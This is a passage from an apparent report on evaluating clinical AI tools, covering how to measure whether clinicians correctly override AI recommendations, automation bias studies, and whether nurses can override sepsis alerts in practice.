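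The list of skills will need regular review. Germenis (2026) argues in *Ontological deskilling* that a skill can stop being useful even if clinicians retain it perfectly, because medicine increasingly groups patients by molecular markers and predicted risk instead of traditional diagnoses. A test of whether doctors can still recognise the old categories unaided might show no decline without measuring what they now need to know.

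## Measuring when clinicians override and whether they are right to

Clinicians able to recognise a wrong recommendation may still accept it because they are rushed or trust the tool. They may also reject a correct one. An evaluation can measure both mistakes only if someone determines which recommendations were correct.

### Three rates

The override rate is the share of recommendations that clinicians override:

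override rate = recommendations overridden ÷ recommendations seen

Two further rates take account of whether the recommendation was any good:

correct-override rate = wrong recommendations overridden ÷ all wrong recommendations seen

needless-override rate = right recommendations overridden ÷ all right recommendations seen

If we treat the clinician as a test for AI errors, the correct-override rate is the test's sensitivity and the needless-override rate is its false-alarm rate.

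Suppose two teams each see 1,000 recommendations, of which 900 are right and 100 are wrong, and each team overrides 150.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 15% | 15% |
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 60 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Correct-override rate | 60% | 90% |
| Right recommendations overridden | 90 of 900 | 60 of 900 |
| Needless-override rate | 10% | 6.7% |
| Correct final decisions | 870 | 930 |

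Team A keeps 810 right recommendations and corrects 60 wrong ones, for 870 correct decisions. Team B keeps 840 and corrects 90, for 930. Either team would have made 900 correct decisions by accepting every recommendation, so Team A's review led to 30 fewer and Team B's to 30 more. A dashboard of override rates would show no difference between the teams.

These totals assume that overriding a wrong recommendation leads to the right decision, and that overriding a right one leads to a wrong decision. The first assumption often fails in hard cases. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026), critical care physicians given difficult written cases without AI chose one of the best treatments only 47% of the time. If only 47% of Team B's overrides of wrong recommendations led to right decisions, it would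 finish with 882 correct decisions, fewer than if it had accepted every recommendation.

The totals also count every mistake equally. Suppose accepting a wrong recommendation does ten times as much harm as a needless override. Accepting everything would then do 1,000 units of harm (100 × 10), while Team A would do 490 (40 × 10 + 90) and Team B 160 (10 × 10 + 60). By this measure, Team A's review cuts the harm by about half, even though the team makes more mistakes than the software alone. A hospital should agree on such weights before it sees the results, because they can change whether a team's review appears to help or harm.

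The raw override rate depends on the tool as much as on the staff. Sánchez cites an external validation of Epic's sepsis model across 38,455 hospital stays, in which only 12% of alerts were correct, so staff could rightly have overridden the other 88%. The rate can also change when staff behavior doesn't. If a software update raised the accuracy of Team B's tool from 90% to 95% and the team kept the same correct-override and needless-override rates, its override rate would fall from 15% to about 11%, even though staff were just as careful. A high or low override rate is therefore neither good nor bad in itself, but a sudden change in it is a reason to investigate.

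### Working out who was right

Researchers encountered this problem with drug alerts long before hospitals had machine learning. Rule-based prescribing software can warn of interactions and allergies, but many of its warnings are irrelevant to the patient. *Reducing Alert Fatigue by Sharing Low-Level Alerts With Patients*, a scoping review, describes how alert fatigue leads clinicians to override relevant alerts as well as irrelevant ones. A high override rate could therefore be due to poor alerts, fatigued staff or both.

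Some studies of drug alerts therefore judge the alert and the response separately. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) assessed whether each alert was clinically appropriate and whether the physician responded appropriately. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, from two Saudi hospitals, used separate criteria for whether an alert should have appeared and whether the clinician should have overridden it. An evaluation of an AI tool likewise needs to judge both the tool's output and the clinician's response to it.

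Overrides are few and easy to find. Reviewing them alone shows what share were correct, which is 40% for Team A and 60% for Team B. It misses the wrong recommendations that staff accepted, which are the ones that reach patients.

Blinded chart review can cover both groups. The reviewers see the patient's record as it stood when the recommendation appeared, but not the recommendation, the clinician's decision or what happened later, since a bad outcome can make a sensible decision look careless. Two reviewers independently list the actions that would have been acceptable, and a third settles disagreements. Someone else then compares their answers with what the AI recommended and what the clinician did. Some cases will stay unclear, and it's better to report them that way than to force them into a category.

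Reviewing a sample takes less work but gives a less precise estimate. Suppose reviewers check all 150 of Team A's overrides and a random 200 of its 850 acceptances. Since 40 of the 850 accepted recommendations were wrong, the reviewers should find about nine wrong ones in their sample. By chance they could easily find six, which would raise their estimate of the correct-override rate to 70%, or 14, which would lower it to 50%.

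Reviewers also make mistakes that distort the correct-override rate badly when wrong recommendations are rare. Suppose they misjudge 5% of the wrong recommendations and 5% of the right ones. They would label 95 of the 100 wrong recommendations as wrong, along with 45 of the 900 right ones. Team B overrode most of the 95 but very few of the 45, so its correct-override rate would appear to be 63% instead of 90%. Rechecking every recommendation first labeled as wrong would remove much of this error.

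An expert panel works better where several answers are acceptable. Before Sivaraman and colleagues recruited participants, five sepsis experts scored all 14 to 16 treatment options that a participant could choose in each case. The researchers could then grade any decision, including ones that neither the AI nor the experts would have made. Panels need a lot of expensive expert time, so they suit a small set of cases that many clinicians will see.

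Planting errors in test cases avoids most of the argument about whether an override was right. The evaluator writes or chooses cases with known answers, changes some of the AI's recommendations so that they are wrong, and counts how many errors each clinician catches. Doing this with real patients would be unethical, so it belongs in a simulation centre. Participants may also be more suspicious than they would be at work, especially if they have already noticed a few errors. A realistic test would hide a small number of errors among many sound recommendations and include enough clinicians to compensate for the few errors each one sees.

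### When an override changes the outcome

It is hard to judge an override by later outcomes because the override itself affects them. Because Adam Hart, the Nevada nurse, refused to give his patient fluids, nobody can know what the fluids would have done to her. The same difficulty arises when staff accept advice. If a nurse responds to a sepsis alert and the patient recovers after getting antibiotics, the recovery doesn't prove that the patient had sepsis.

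Outcomes can also be missing for overrides but not for accepted advice. A laboratory can identify a polyp that an endoscopist removes after the software marks it, but there is no tissue to test if the endoscopist ignores the mark. An evaluation based on laboratory results would therefore include very few overrides.

One partial solution uses patient records from before clinicians had the tool. The evaluator calculates what the AI would have recommended for each patient, then gives more weight to patients whose clinicians did the same. The weighted average of their outcomes estimates what would happen if clinicians always followed the AI. This method is called weighted importance sampling. Sivaraman and colleagues applied it to 6,928 patients with probable sepsis, using a model that recommends fluids and drugs to raise blood pressure.

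The model's recommendations scored 2.97 points higher than the clinicians' decisions (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 4.61) on a scale that combines outcomes at discharge with changes in how ill patients were. In complex cases, where the reasonable treatments varied widely, the model scored 1.43 points lower than the clinicians, though the interval (−4.21 to 1.83) includes zero. A hospital that saw only the overall result might have concluded that clinicians should override the model less, but it would have had no evidence for that in complex cases.

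The method also depends on the record containing the clinicians' reasons for their choices. If they avoided fluids because of something they saw at the bedside and never wrote down, the comparison will be biased against them or against the model. Because the method produces averages, it can't show whether a particular override was right.

A randomised trial of the whole service avoids the missing outcome. In the Swedish MASAI trial, which Sánchez reviews, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. They then counted the cancers found between screening rounds, including any that readers had missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, which met the trial's test for AI support being no worse. This is good evidence about the combined work of the readers and the software,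 but it doesn't show which disagreements with the software the readers got right.

### What the logs miss

Evaluators also need to know what the clinician did, but audit logs often record this poorly. Clinicians sometimes disregard the AI without entering a response, as when an endoscopist ignores a box it has drawn on the image or a nurse closes a chart without answering an alert. Counting a missing response as acceptance makes the override rate too low, while counting it as an override includes people who never noticed the alert.

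Acceptance is just as ambiguous. The log records the same click from a clinician who checked the recommendation, one who didn't read it, and one who thought it was wrong but didn't feel able to refuse. Timing helps a little, because a clinician who accepts a long treatment plan one second after it appears can't have read it, though they may already have decided on the same treatment.

A doctor might also accept a recommendation and then cancel the order two hours later, after a laboratory result arrives. The acceptance may have been right at the time, so the evaluator should record what new information came in before counting the change as an override. Conversely, a doctor sometimes dismisses an alert to finish something else, then places the recommended order by hand 20 minutes later.

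What counts as a response to an alert depends partly on the definition used. *Evaluation of Provider Clinical Decision Support System Adoption Rates*, which covers 96 alerts about preventive care and chronic disease, counted a response only if the alert triggered an action such as placing an order, documenting a diagnosis or opening an order set (a prepared list of orders). Acknowledging, deferring or dismissing the alert did not count. This rule therefore counts a doctor who opens the order set but orders nothing, and misses one who dismisses the alert and orders the test by hand.

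Douthit, Musser and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at the "Right" Format for Clinical Decision Support*, suggest a way round this. They evaluated a new alert format over the 19 weeks before and after its introduction, measuring both how clinicians responded to the alert and whether they completed the task it was about. For a treatment recommendation, the equivalent is to compare the advice with the orders in force after a fixed period, perhaps two hours for sepsis and two days for a change in long-term medication.

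When a language model gives advice in prose, there may be no button press to record whether the doctor accepted or overrode it. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial, tested whether a classifier could tell notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help from notes by doctors who hadn't. The classifier did little better than chance (an F1 score of 0.57), and the researchers took this as compelling evidence that doctors had not simply adopted the chatbot's content. That conclusion is too strong, because the notes would also look alike if doctors had adopted assessments that resembled their own, and a classifier trained on whole notes could miss a handful of copied errors.

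### Edits to AI-drafted notes

AI scribes don't make recommendations, so the nearest equivalent of an override is an edit that corrects the draft. The equivalent of the correct-override rate is the share of errors in the draft that the clinician fixes before signing. Calculating it requires comparing the draft and the signed note with a recording or transcript of the consultation. The rate excludes changes of style. The equivalent of a needless override is an edit that makes a correct statement wrong, which is worth counting separately from harmless rewording.

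Ekstrom describes how an error in a draft note could spread once a clinician accepts it. The draft might leave out a warning symptom, add problems the patient doesn't have, or attribute a relative's words to the patient. The next clinician and the billing coders then rely on the note. Ekstrom also finds that the few published error analyses report frequent omissions, and that accuracy falls as consultations get more complicated. Omissions are probably harder to catch than false statements, because the clinician has to remember what is missing.

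Suppose auditors check 50 consultations and find 40 errors in the drafts, of which 15 are false statements and 25 are omissions. If clinicians fixed 12 of the false statements (80%) and 10 of the omissions (40%), the edit log would show those 22 corrections but not the 18 errors that went into the record.

Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries*, reports that human review failed to catch some AI errors before the summaries reached patients. A signature on an AI draft is therefore weak evidence that somebody checked it.

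### Overriding the tool and not using it

Disuse means a clinician doesn't open the tool, so there is no recommendation to override. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a four-week trial in a busy emergency department of SHAKED, a decision support system that uses several language models. The trial followed 1,138 patients in two parallel units, only one of which had the tool.

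Experts rated 99 of 100 sampled outputs as clinically appropriate, yet use fell from 68% to 30% over the study. The odds that a physician would open the tool fell by 28% with each additional hour on shift (odds ratio 0.72, 0.62 to 0.83). At that rate, a physician with an even chance of opening it at the start of a shift would have about a 21% chance four hours later. Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units.

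Yesil blames fatigue, which is plausible, but crowding or a change in the kind of patient arriving later in the day could produce the same odds ratio. The odds ratio also doesn't show why use fell from week to week. Physicians may have tried the tool while it was new, then opened it only for cases where they thought it was worthwhile. They had roughly three times the odds of using it for radiology consultations, which suggests they were choosing when to use it and weren't just exhausted.

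An evaluator who confuses disuse with overriding will get the wrong override rate. Suppose a tool makes one recommendation for each of 1,000 patients, and physicians open 300 of them and override 30. The override rate is 30 out of 300, or 10%. Dividing by all 1,000 patients would give 3%, and counting the 700 unopened recommendations as overrides would give 73%.

The remedies differ too. If physicians open a tool and reject good advice, the hospital needs to find out why they distrust it. If they don't open the tool, the advice may be fine and the extra clicks may be the problem. Evaluators should therefore report the three override rates together with the share of eligible cases in which staff opened the tool. They should expect the override rates to shift as use falls, because the cases in which clinicians still use the tool won't be typical.

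### Experiments on automation bias

The mammography experiment in Sánchez's review tested 27 radiologists on 50 mammograms. The suggestions they received were correct for the first ten, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. Wrong suggestions reduced accuracy more among less experienced readers: from 82% to 46% for the very experienced, from 81.3% to 24.8% for the moderately experienced, and from 79.7% to 19.8% for the inexperienced.

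These results give rough override rates. Very experienced readers rejected at least 46% of the wrong suggestions, and inexperienced readers at least 20%. These are minimums because some readers may have rejected one wrong category and chosen another. Both groups rejected about a fifth of the right suggestions. Experience seems to have helped readers spot wrong suggestions but made little difference to how willing they were to follow right ones.

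AI can also mislead clinicians by failing to mark something, which leaves them no output to override. In another study that Sánchez reviews, ten NHS breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately filled the test set with AI errors. But it suggests that a hospital could have an excellent correct-override rate and still miss cancers that its readers would have found without AI. Test sets should include some cases in which the AI fails to mark something it should have.

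Training is only a partial remedy. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. Reviewers scored the answers without knowing which group each physician was in.

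Physicians who saw error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those who saw errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference, averaged over all six cases, was 14 points (8.3 to 19.7). If the errors did not affect scores on the three sound cases, the difference on the flawed ones was about 28 points.

The trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse, because every physician had taken the course. The gap between the groups also combines the harm of bad advice with the loss of good advice, because the comparison group received correct advice rather than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a separate simulation with 223 healthcare professionals in which incorrect AI advice did push accuracy significantly below the baseline.

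Warning clinicians about a specific case may help more than general training. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy on benchmarks and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic-light colour. The rating averaged the scores of three language models from different families. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher (1.4 to 13.9) than those who did not. Using planted errors may make this method look more effective than it is, because other models can detect a mistake that a researcher inserted but may share the mistakes that a model makes by itself.

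The form of the advice also matters. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 US radiologists diagnosed 20 cases each. One group worked without AI, and the others saw advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats. The researchers counted an override whenever the radiologist's diagnosis differed from the model's, and they reported overrides separately for right and wrong diagnoses. The table gives ranges because the rates also varied with whether the model's explanation was correct.

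| Format of advice | Wrong diagnoses overridden | Right diagnoses overridden |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 69% to 75% | 10% to 19% |
| Five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood | 20% to 37% | 12% to 25% |
| Diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 70% | 6% to 9% |

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, 12.2 percentage points above those without AI. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors. The table supports this when the step-by-step group is compared with the group that saw a ranked list, but radiologists who saw only a diagnosis rejected wrong ones just as often. The step-by-step group differed from them by overriding correct diagnoses less often. The model was also right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step. The rates for rejecting wrong diagnoses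 rest on few cases, since the model was wrong in only four of the 20 cases with reasoning, five with only a diagnosis and seven with the list.

Explanations don't reliably protect clinicians from being misled by a biased model. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes an experiment in which predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy to 61.7%. Adding explanations raised it to 63.9%, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

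Evidence on prescribing includes studies of simpler software. *Black Box Warning*, a review of language models in infectious disease care, cites a study in which erroneous alerts during electronic prescribing increased prescribing errors overall. In another, clinicians accepted a quarter of the automated heart-tracing reports that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. In 10% of cases, patients received unnecessary drugs to control their heart rhythm or prevent clots.

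Physicians in the sepsis experiment also moved towards the AI's choice of treatment. They chose the treatment the model would have recommended in 8.0% of decisions without advice, and in 26.8% when they could see the recommendation. The increase was not significantly different when the recommendation was poor, which is consistent with automation bias.

That comparison with unaided physicians is useful for any evaluation because a clinician who agrees with the AI may have reached the same conclusion alone. Agreement therefore overstates the AI's influence. Physicians matched the model's recommendation in about 27% of decisions, but seeing it can account for only about 19 percentage points of that.

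The opposite bias, algorithm aversion, causes needless overrides. It is the tendency to distrust algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate than people are. According to Medical Economics, roughly 75% of studies of algorithm aversion have found it, and it is strongest among highly trained experts such as physicians. A hospital that responds to automation bias by telling staff to be more sceptical could therefore raise the rates of both correct and needless overrides. In the worked example, each percentage-point rise in the needless-override rate loses nine correct decisions, while the same rise in the correct-override rate gains one.

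Some of clinicians' deference to wrong AI advice may have little to do with automation. Sánchez cites an experiment in which identical wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. If people rely on advice when they are unsure, whatever its source, hospitals could test second opinions from colleagues in the same way.

### Whether reliance is the right thing to measure

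All these rates measure reliance, or how far clinicians follow the AI. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that researchers depend on this measure too much. They group it with trust, acceptance and performance on the AI's own task under the acronym TRAP. They think these measures suit simple situations in which a person and a model decide exactly the same question, but that much clinical work isn't like that.

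They argue that clinicians can do more than accept or reject advice. A clinician may follow one part of a treatment plan, or get an idea from it and do something else. Experiments also tend to give the AI an unrealistic role. A physician in a study reviews a case and then considers the AI's opinion, but in a hospital the same opinion might arrive as an alert after the physician has placed the order. It would then be useless, however much physicians trusted it in the study.

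They add that the AI's task may be only a small part of what the clinician is trying to achieve. A wrong diagnosis might prompt a doctor to order a test or arrange an early follow-up that helps the patient anyway. Clinicians may also find unplanned uses for the AI, such as showing its explanation to a patient or using it to justify a decision to colleagues. An override rate would not capture these effects.

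The paper is a position statement and doesn't test these claims. The 2026 sepsis experiment, which has the same lead author, tests the claim about partial use. It randomly assigned 228 US physicians to see a single recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. The researchers arranged the possible treatments on a grid, with fluids along one side and blood-pressure drugs along the other, to measure how far each decision was from the advice.

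| Advice | Best treatments chosen | Best treatments if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | |
| Single recommendation | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

The single recommendation was usually poor, yet physicians who saw it made better decisions than those who saw options to avoid. They may also have done better than physicians without AI, though that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). Physicians shown the recommendation followed it exactly in 26.8% of decisions and chose a treatment one step away on the grid in another 33.2%. If each decision were logged only as an acceptance or a rejection, the override rate would be 73%, and nearly half of those overrides would be treatments one step from the recommendation.

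Sivaraman and colleagues call this "advice adaptation", meaning that physicians took a weak recommendation and improved it. Some said the advice had made them think harder about the patient. The evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. Physicians without advice chose treatments one step from the model's recommendation just as often overall, at 33.3%. But with good advice, the share of these near misses fell from 48.7% to 21.3%. With poor advice, it rose from 25.5% to 38.8%, though that rise alone could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

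Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues want researchers to decide which behaviour matters and then build the most realistic test of it they can, rather than start with reliance. For example, a radiologist could write a free-text report, as for a real patient, instead of accepting or rejecting a diagnosis. Other tests could simulate a conversation with a patient or a discussion within the care team. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues would also measure how well clinicians achieve their own goals, and have clinicians try working models early, while designers can still change what the tool does. They don't propose abandoning reliance measures.

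Their criticism is strongest when reliance is treated as a goal. A tool that everyone follows may do nothing for patients, and physicians can make good use of a tool whose advice they rarely follow. The quality of final decisions with and without the tool is a better main outcome for an evaluation. But a hospital whose safety case depends on staff catching the AI's errors still needs to measure correct overrides to know how many errors they catch. A good average decision score could hide a few dangerous recommendations that everyone accepted.

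Reviewers usually class AI recommendations as accepted or rejected. Adding "adapted" would answer much of the objection about partial use, and reviewers could judge the quality of the final decision in all three categories. This takes little extra work because they have to read the final orders anyway. It would work for treatment plans and diagnoses, but not for a polyp marker, where the endoscopist either examines the spot or doesn't.

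Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues also warn against applying results from one AI role to another, since an AI may act as an assistant, a colleague, a reference book or an alarm. A hospital shouldn't use the correct-override rate of radiologists reading test cases as the target for nurses answering sepsis alerts. It needs a baseline from its own staff using the tool in the role it will have on the ward.

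## Testing whether staff can override in practice

A chart review can show that a nurse accepted a wrong recommendation, but not whether the nurse was free to refuse it. *Nurses vs. AI*, a Becker's Hospital Review summary of a Wall Street Journal report, describes how Melissa Beebe, a nurse at UC Davis, received an alert that a patient had sepsis. She was sure it was wrong because the patient had leukaemia, which she thought the algorithm had ignored. But she said that hospital rules required her to follow the sepsis protocol, that she needed a physician's approval to override the alert, and that she could face discipline if she turned out to be wrong. She drew the patient's blood, despite the risk of infection, and the test came back negative.

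The hospital, however, said that the protocol was a recommendation, that a nurse who disagrees should use clinical judgment and contact the physician, and that it disciplines nurses for an override only if the decision is "blatantly against standards of care". If that account is right, Beebe had a formal right to override and either didn't know about it or didn't trust it. The negative test doesn't prove that drawing blood was a mistake, since doctors often test for sepsis to rule it out.

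### Six conditions for a real override

To override in practice, a clinician must know that the recommendation comes from AI, be able to judge it, and have enough time. The clinician also needs the authority to refuse without a supervisor's approval, a working control, another option for the patient, and protection from punishment afterwards. Beebe's alert could fail at any of these points.

The nurse knew that an algorithm had produced the alert, but a colleague who acts on it later might not, because once someone turns a sepsis alert into an order, the next nurse sees only the order. In a survey by a nursing website, *Nurses Are Being Asked to Use AI Tools They Don't Trust* (2026), 7% of nurses weren't sure whether they had used AI at work in the past 30 days.

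Judging the alert was harder. "I can't know why," Beebe told the Journal. "I just have to do it." She had a reason to doubt the alert but couldn't check whether the model had allowed for leukaemia. If the screen had shown that an abnormal white cell count had raised the score, she could have told the physician that the leukaemia explained the count.

Time pressure also makes staff more likely to comply. A nurse can draw blood in a few minutes, but finding a physician to approve an override may take much longer, and the nurse's other patients are waiting.

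By Beebe's account, the right to override failed mainly because nurses lacked the authority to use it. Other hospitals give nurses more authority. At UC San Diego, nurses decide whether to tell the physician about a COMPOSER alert, and Boussina and colleagues report that nurses passed on about 55% of alerts. Some limits on authority are reasonable, since a nurse can't prescribe a different drug. But a nurse can pause a blood draw without waiting for permission and tell the physician at the same time.

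A "decline" button is little use if the order stays in the queue or the alert returns ten minutes later. A nurse who declines an alert also needs another way to check a patient who might still have sepsis, such as repeating the vital signs in half an hour or asking for a bedside review. For treatment advice, clinicians should be able to change a recommendation as well as refuse it, because Sivaraman and colleagues found that physicians often took weak advice and improved it.

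The last condition is the hardest to verify. Beebe and her employer disagreed about whether she could face discipline, and a written assurance doesn't settle that. An employer can also punish staff with a worse roster or a poor appraisal, which no policy on overrides would mention.

An override can fail if any of the six conditions is missing. If each condition held for 90% of alerts, and the failures were independent, all six would hold for only 53% of them (0.9⁶).

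### Auditing the rules, the steps and the clock

A policy audit reviews the hospital's documents, which for a sepsis alert include the sepsis protocol, the escalation and disciplinary policies, and the training slides. The auditor looks for who may decline the recommendation, whose approval they need, what happens if that person doesn't answer, and what could lead to discipline. Documents can conflict, for example when a protocol requires nurses to use their judgment but a ward target rewards them for drawing blood within an hour of every alert.

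The auditor then asks a random sample of staff the same questions. If the policy lets nurses decline but only 6 of 20 nurses know it, the other 14 don't have that right in practice. This check would have exposed the disagreement at UC Davis before a patient was involved.

An observer counts the steps as a nurse accepts one recommendation and overrides another in a training copy of the record system. Accepting might take two clicks, while overriding takes seven clicks, a typed reason and a phone call. Some extra steps are worth keeping. A brief reason helps evaluators work out later whether the override was correct, but a compulsory phone call at 3 a.m. may stop the nurse from overriding at all.

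Time to override runs from when the recommendation appears until someone cancels the action or puts it safely on hold. An average can hide the worst delays. Of 20 overrides, 18 might take four minutes and two might take 40 because the physician was in surgery. If the protocol calls for blood within 15 minutes, those two would be too late. The most useful figure is therefore the share of overrides that staff complete before the recommended action is due, with nights and weekends reported separately.

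The audit log does not show when staff tried to override an alert and gave up. A nurse who pages a physician, waits ten minutes and then draws the blood is recorded as having accepted the alert. Evaluators can find some of these cases by comparing alert times with paging records, but they will need surveys and simulations to find the rest.

### Asking staff about pressure and reprisal

The most direct survey figures come from a survey of 1,042 registered nurses by National Nurses United, a US nurses' union. According to Becker's Hospital Review, 24% said AI had prompted them to make choices about patient care and staffing that they believed were not in patients' best interest. Of those nurses, 17% said they could override the algorithm, 31% said they could not, and 34% said they needed permission from a physician or supervisor. Becker's doesn't account for the other 18%.

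The 31% refers to about 78 nurses, or 7% of everyone surveyed. The question also covered staffing, so some of those nurses may have been unable to change a shift allocation rather than a patient's treatment. Nurses who quickly dismissed a bad alert might also have forgotten it, which would make overriding look harder than it usually is.

Becker's Hospital Review doesn't report how National Nurses United (NNU) chose the nurses it surveyed. The union campaigns for limits on AI, and members with a complaint may have been more likely to reply. NNU's later survey has the same weakness. Advisory Board (2024) reports that it covered more than 2,300 nurses, about half of whom said their employer used algorithms to rate how ill patients were and how much nursing they needed. Of those, 69% said their own assessments differed from the computer's. The figure doesn't show how often they differed or who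 was right. NNU used the results to call for an immediate pause on introducing AI in health care.

Surveys from outside the unions support some of the concerns. In the nursing website's survey, 60% of nurses with experience of AI said their employer hadn't provided adequate training, and 40% said nurses had no meaningful say in choosing the tools. But nobody independent of the unions seems to have tested the main concern by asking a large sample of nurses whether they may override AI, so the 17% and 31% figures remain unconfirmed.

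*Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts* (Clej, Fizedean and colleagues, 2026), an academic survey of nurses at a hospital in Timișoara, Romania, offers a better method. Of the 271 nurses approached, 239 returned complete questionnaires. In one item, nurses reported whether they felt "pressured to follow a system-generated recommendation" that conflicted with their judgment. The survey also measured psychological safety, the shared belief that people can raise concerns or admit mistakes without suffering for it.

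In a survey of nurses, the third most resistant to AI had the strongest intention to override alerts and the weakest sense of psychological safety. Clej and colleagues suggest that overriding may become reflexive or covert when people don't feel safe speaking up. The survey measured intentions at one point in time, so it can't show what caused this pattern or what nurses actually did. Still, it is a good reason not to treat a high override rate as a sign that staff feel free.

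Clej and colleagues collected answers anonymously and let managers see only summaries for each unit. But ward leaders handed out the questionnaire, which may have made some nurses cautious. A hospital could have an outside organisation hand it out instead and withhold results for any group smaller than ten.

Evaluators should survey staff on whether, in the past month, they followed an AI recommendation they thought was wrong, and why. The answer options could include having no time, needing permission, finding no way to decline, fearing discipline and fearing a lawsuit. Each of these problems needs a different fix. Evaluators should also ask staff who did override what happened to them afterwards.

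Evaluators can check those answers against personnel records. If the hospital disciplined staff after 6 of 20 mistaken overrides (30%) but only 2 of 40 mistaken acceptances (5%), staff who saw that pattern would reasonably conclude that agreeing with the AI was safer for them. The cases would still need individual review, because the overrides may have caused more harm.

### Simulated shifts with a planted error

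A simulation can test all six conditions together. In the closest published example, *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), Festor, Nagendran and colleagues put 38 intensive care physicians in a simulated ward at Imperial College London. Each physician saw six patients with sepsis, represented by a mannequin with a working monitor and a paper chart. They prescribed fluids and a drug to raise blood pressure, saw an AI recommendation, and could then change their prescription.

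The researchers had written the six recommendations themselves. Four were safe and two were unsafe, with extreme doses. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, a companion paper, reports that other doctors tried the cases before the study and agreed with the safe and unsafe labels 93% of the time. The first recommendation was always safe, so that physicians would begin with some trust in the system.

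Physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones if a machine were about to carry them out. The paper's abstract says 92% of unsafe recommendations were rejected, but that includes cases where physicians asked for a senior colleague's opinion. Festor and colleagues assumed the colleague would probably have rejected the advice, but in a real hospital the colleague might be asleep or might agree with the AI.

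The experiment also tested social pressure. After one of the two unsafe recommendations, an actor playing the bedside nurse made three scripted attempts to change the physician's mind. Only two of the 38 physicians, both junior, switched from stopping the recommendation to accepting it. That small number is encouraging, but the nurse had less formal authority than the physician. A nurse under pressure from a consultant would find it harder to resist.

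These results probably overstate how often physicians would stop unsafe advice at work. The physicians in the study were under no time pressure, and being asked about stopping the recommendation may have made them doubt it. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that extreme doses are easier to spot. The physicians also never had to find a button, reach a colleague or cancel an order, so the study measured whether they decided against the advice but not whether they could have stopped it.

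A hospital can include those obstacles in its own simulated shift. A nurse might look after four simulated patients using a training copy of the record system and the hospital's real sepsis protocol. One alert recommends rapid fluids for a patient whose dialysis catheter is a sign that the fluids could be dangerous, as in Adam Hart's case. An actor playing the charge nurse says the protocol requires the fluids, and the physician's phone goes unanswered for five minutes. Other alerts are correct, so that a nurse can't get full marks by refusing everything.

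Observers score three things:

- **Noticing:** the nurse identifies the problem, either aloud during the shift or in answer to an open question straight afterwards.
- **Deciding:** the nurse tries to decline, pause or challenge the recommendation.
- **Stopping:** the fluids have not started by the time the protocol says they should.

In a drill with 40 nurses, the results might look like this:

| Stage | Nurses who reached it | Share of the previous stage |
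|---|---|---|
| Noticed the error | 34 of 40 | 85% |
| Decided against it | 30 of 34 | 88% |
| Stopped it in time | 18 of 30 | 60% |

Overall, 45% of the nurses stopped the wrong recommendation, with a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. Six didn't notice the error, four noticed it but went along, and 12 tried to stop it and failed. Training might help the six who didn't notice, but it would do little for the 12 who tried, because they already knew what to do and couldn't reach anyone with the authority to approve an override.

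The hospital could test that explanation by randomly assigning nurses to the current rule or to one that lets them pause the fluids without approval. It would need about 38 nurses in each group to detect a rise from 45% to 75%, according to the sample-size formula used earlier for colonoscopies. It should debrief all the nurses afterwards and keep individual scores out of personnel files, or the drill will give them another reason to fear overriding.

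### What the law asks of hospitals

A hospital can measure whether it meets requirements in laws and bills on clinical AI, even those that don't bind it. The most detailed of these laws and bills is the *Right to Override Act* (S. 2997), which Senators Ed Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the U.S. Senate on 9 October 2025. The Senate referred it to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions.

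As introduced, the U.S. Senate bill would require employers to let health professionals override an AI output when they judge it appropriate for the patient. It would ban employers from punishing an override with dismissal, discipline, worse schedules or poor appraisals. The Labor Department could fine an employer up to $76,987 per violation of that ban, or ten times as much for repeat violations, and staff could sue. The table lists a suggested measure for each main requirement.

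| Requirement in the bill | Possible measure |
|---|---|
| Staff can override "in a timely manner" | Share of overrides completed before the action is due |
| Training on when and how to override | Share of staff who can do it in the training system |
| A committee with at least as many non-managers as managers, meeting quarterly | Membership lists and minutes |
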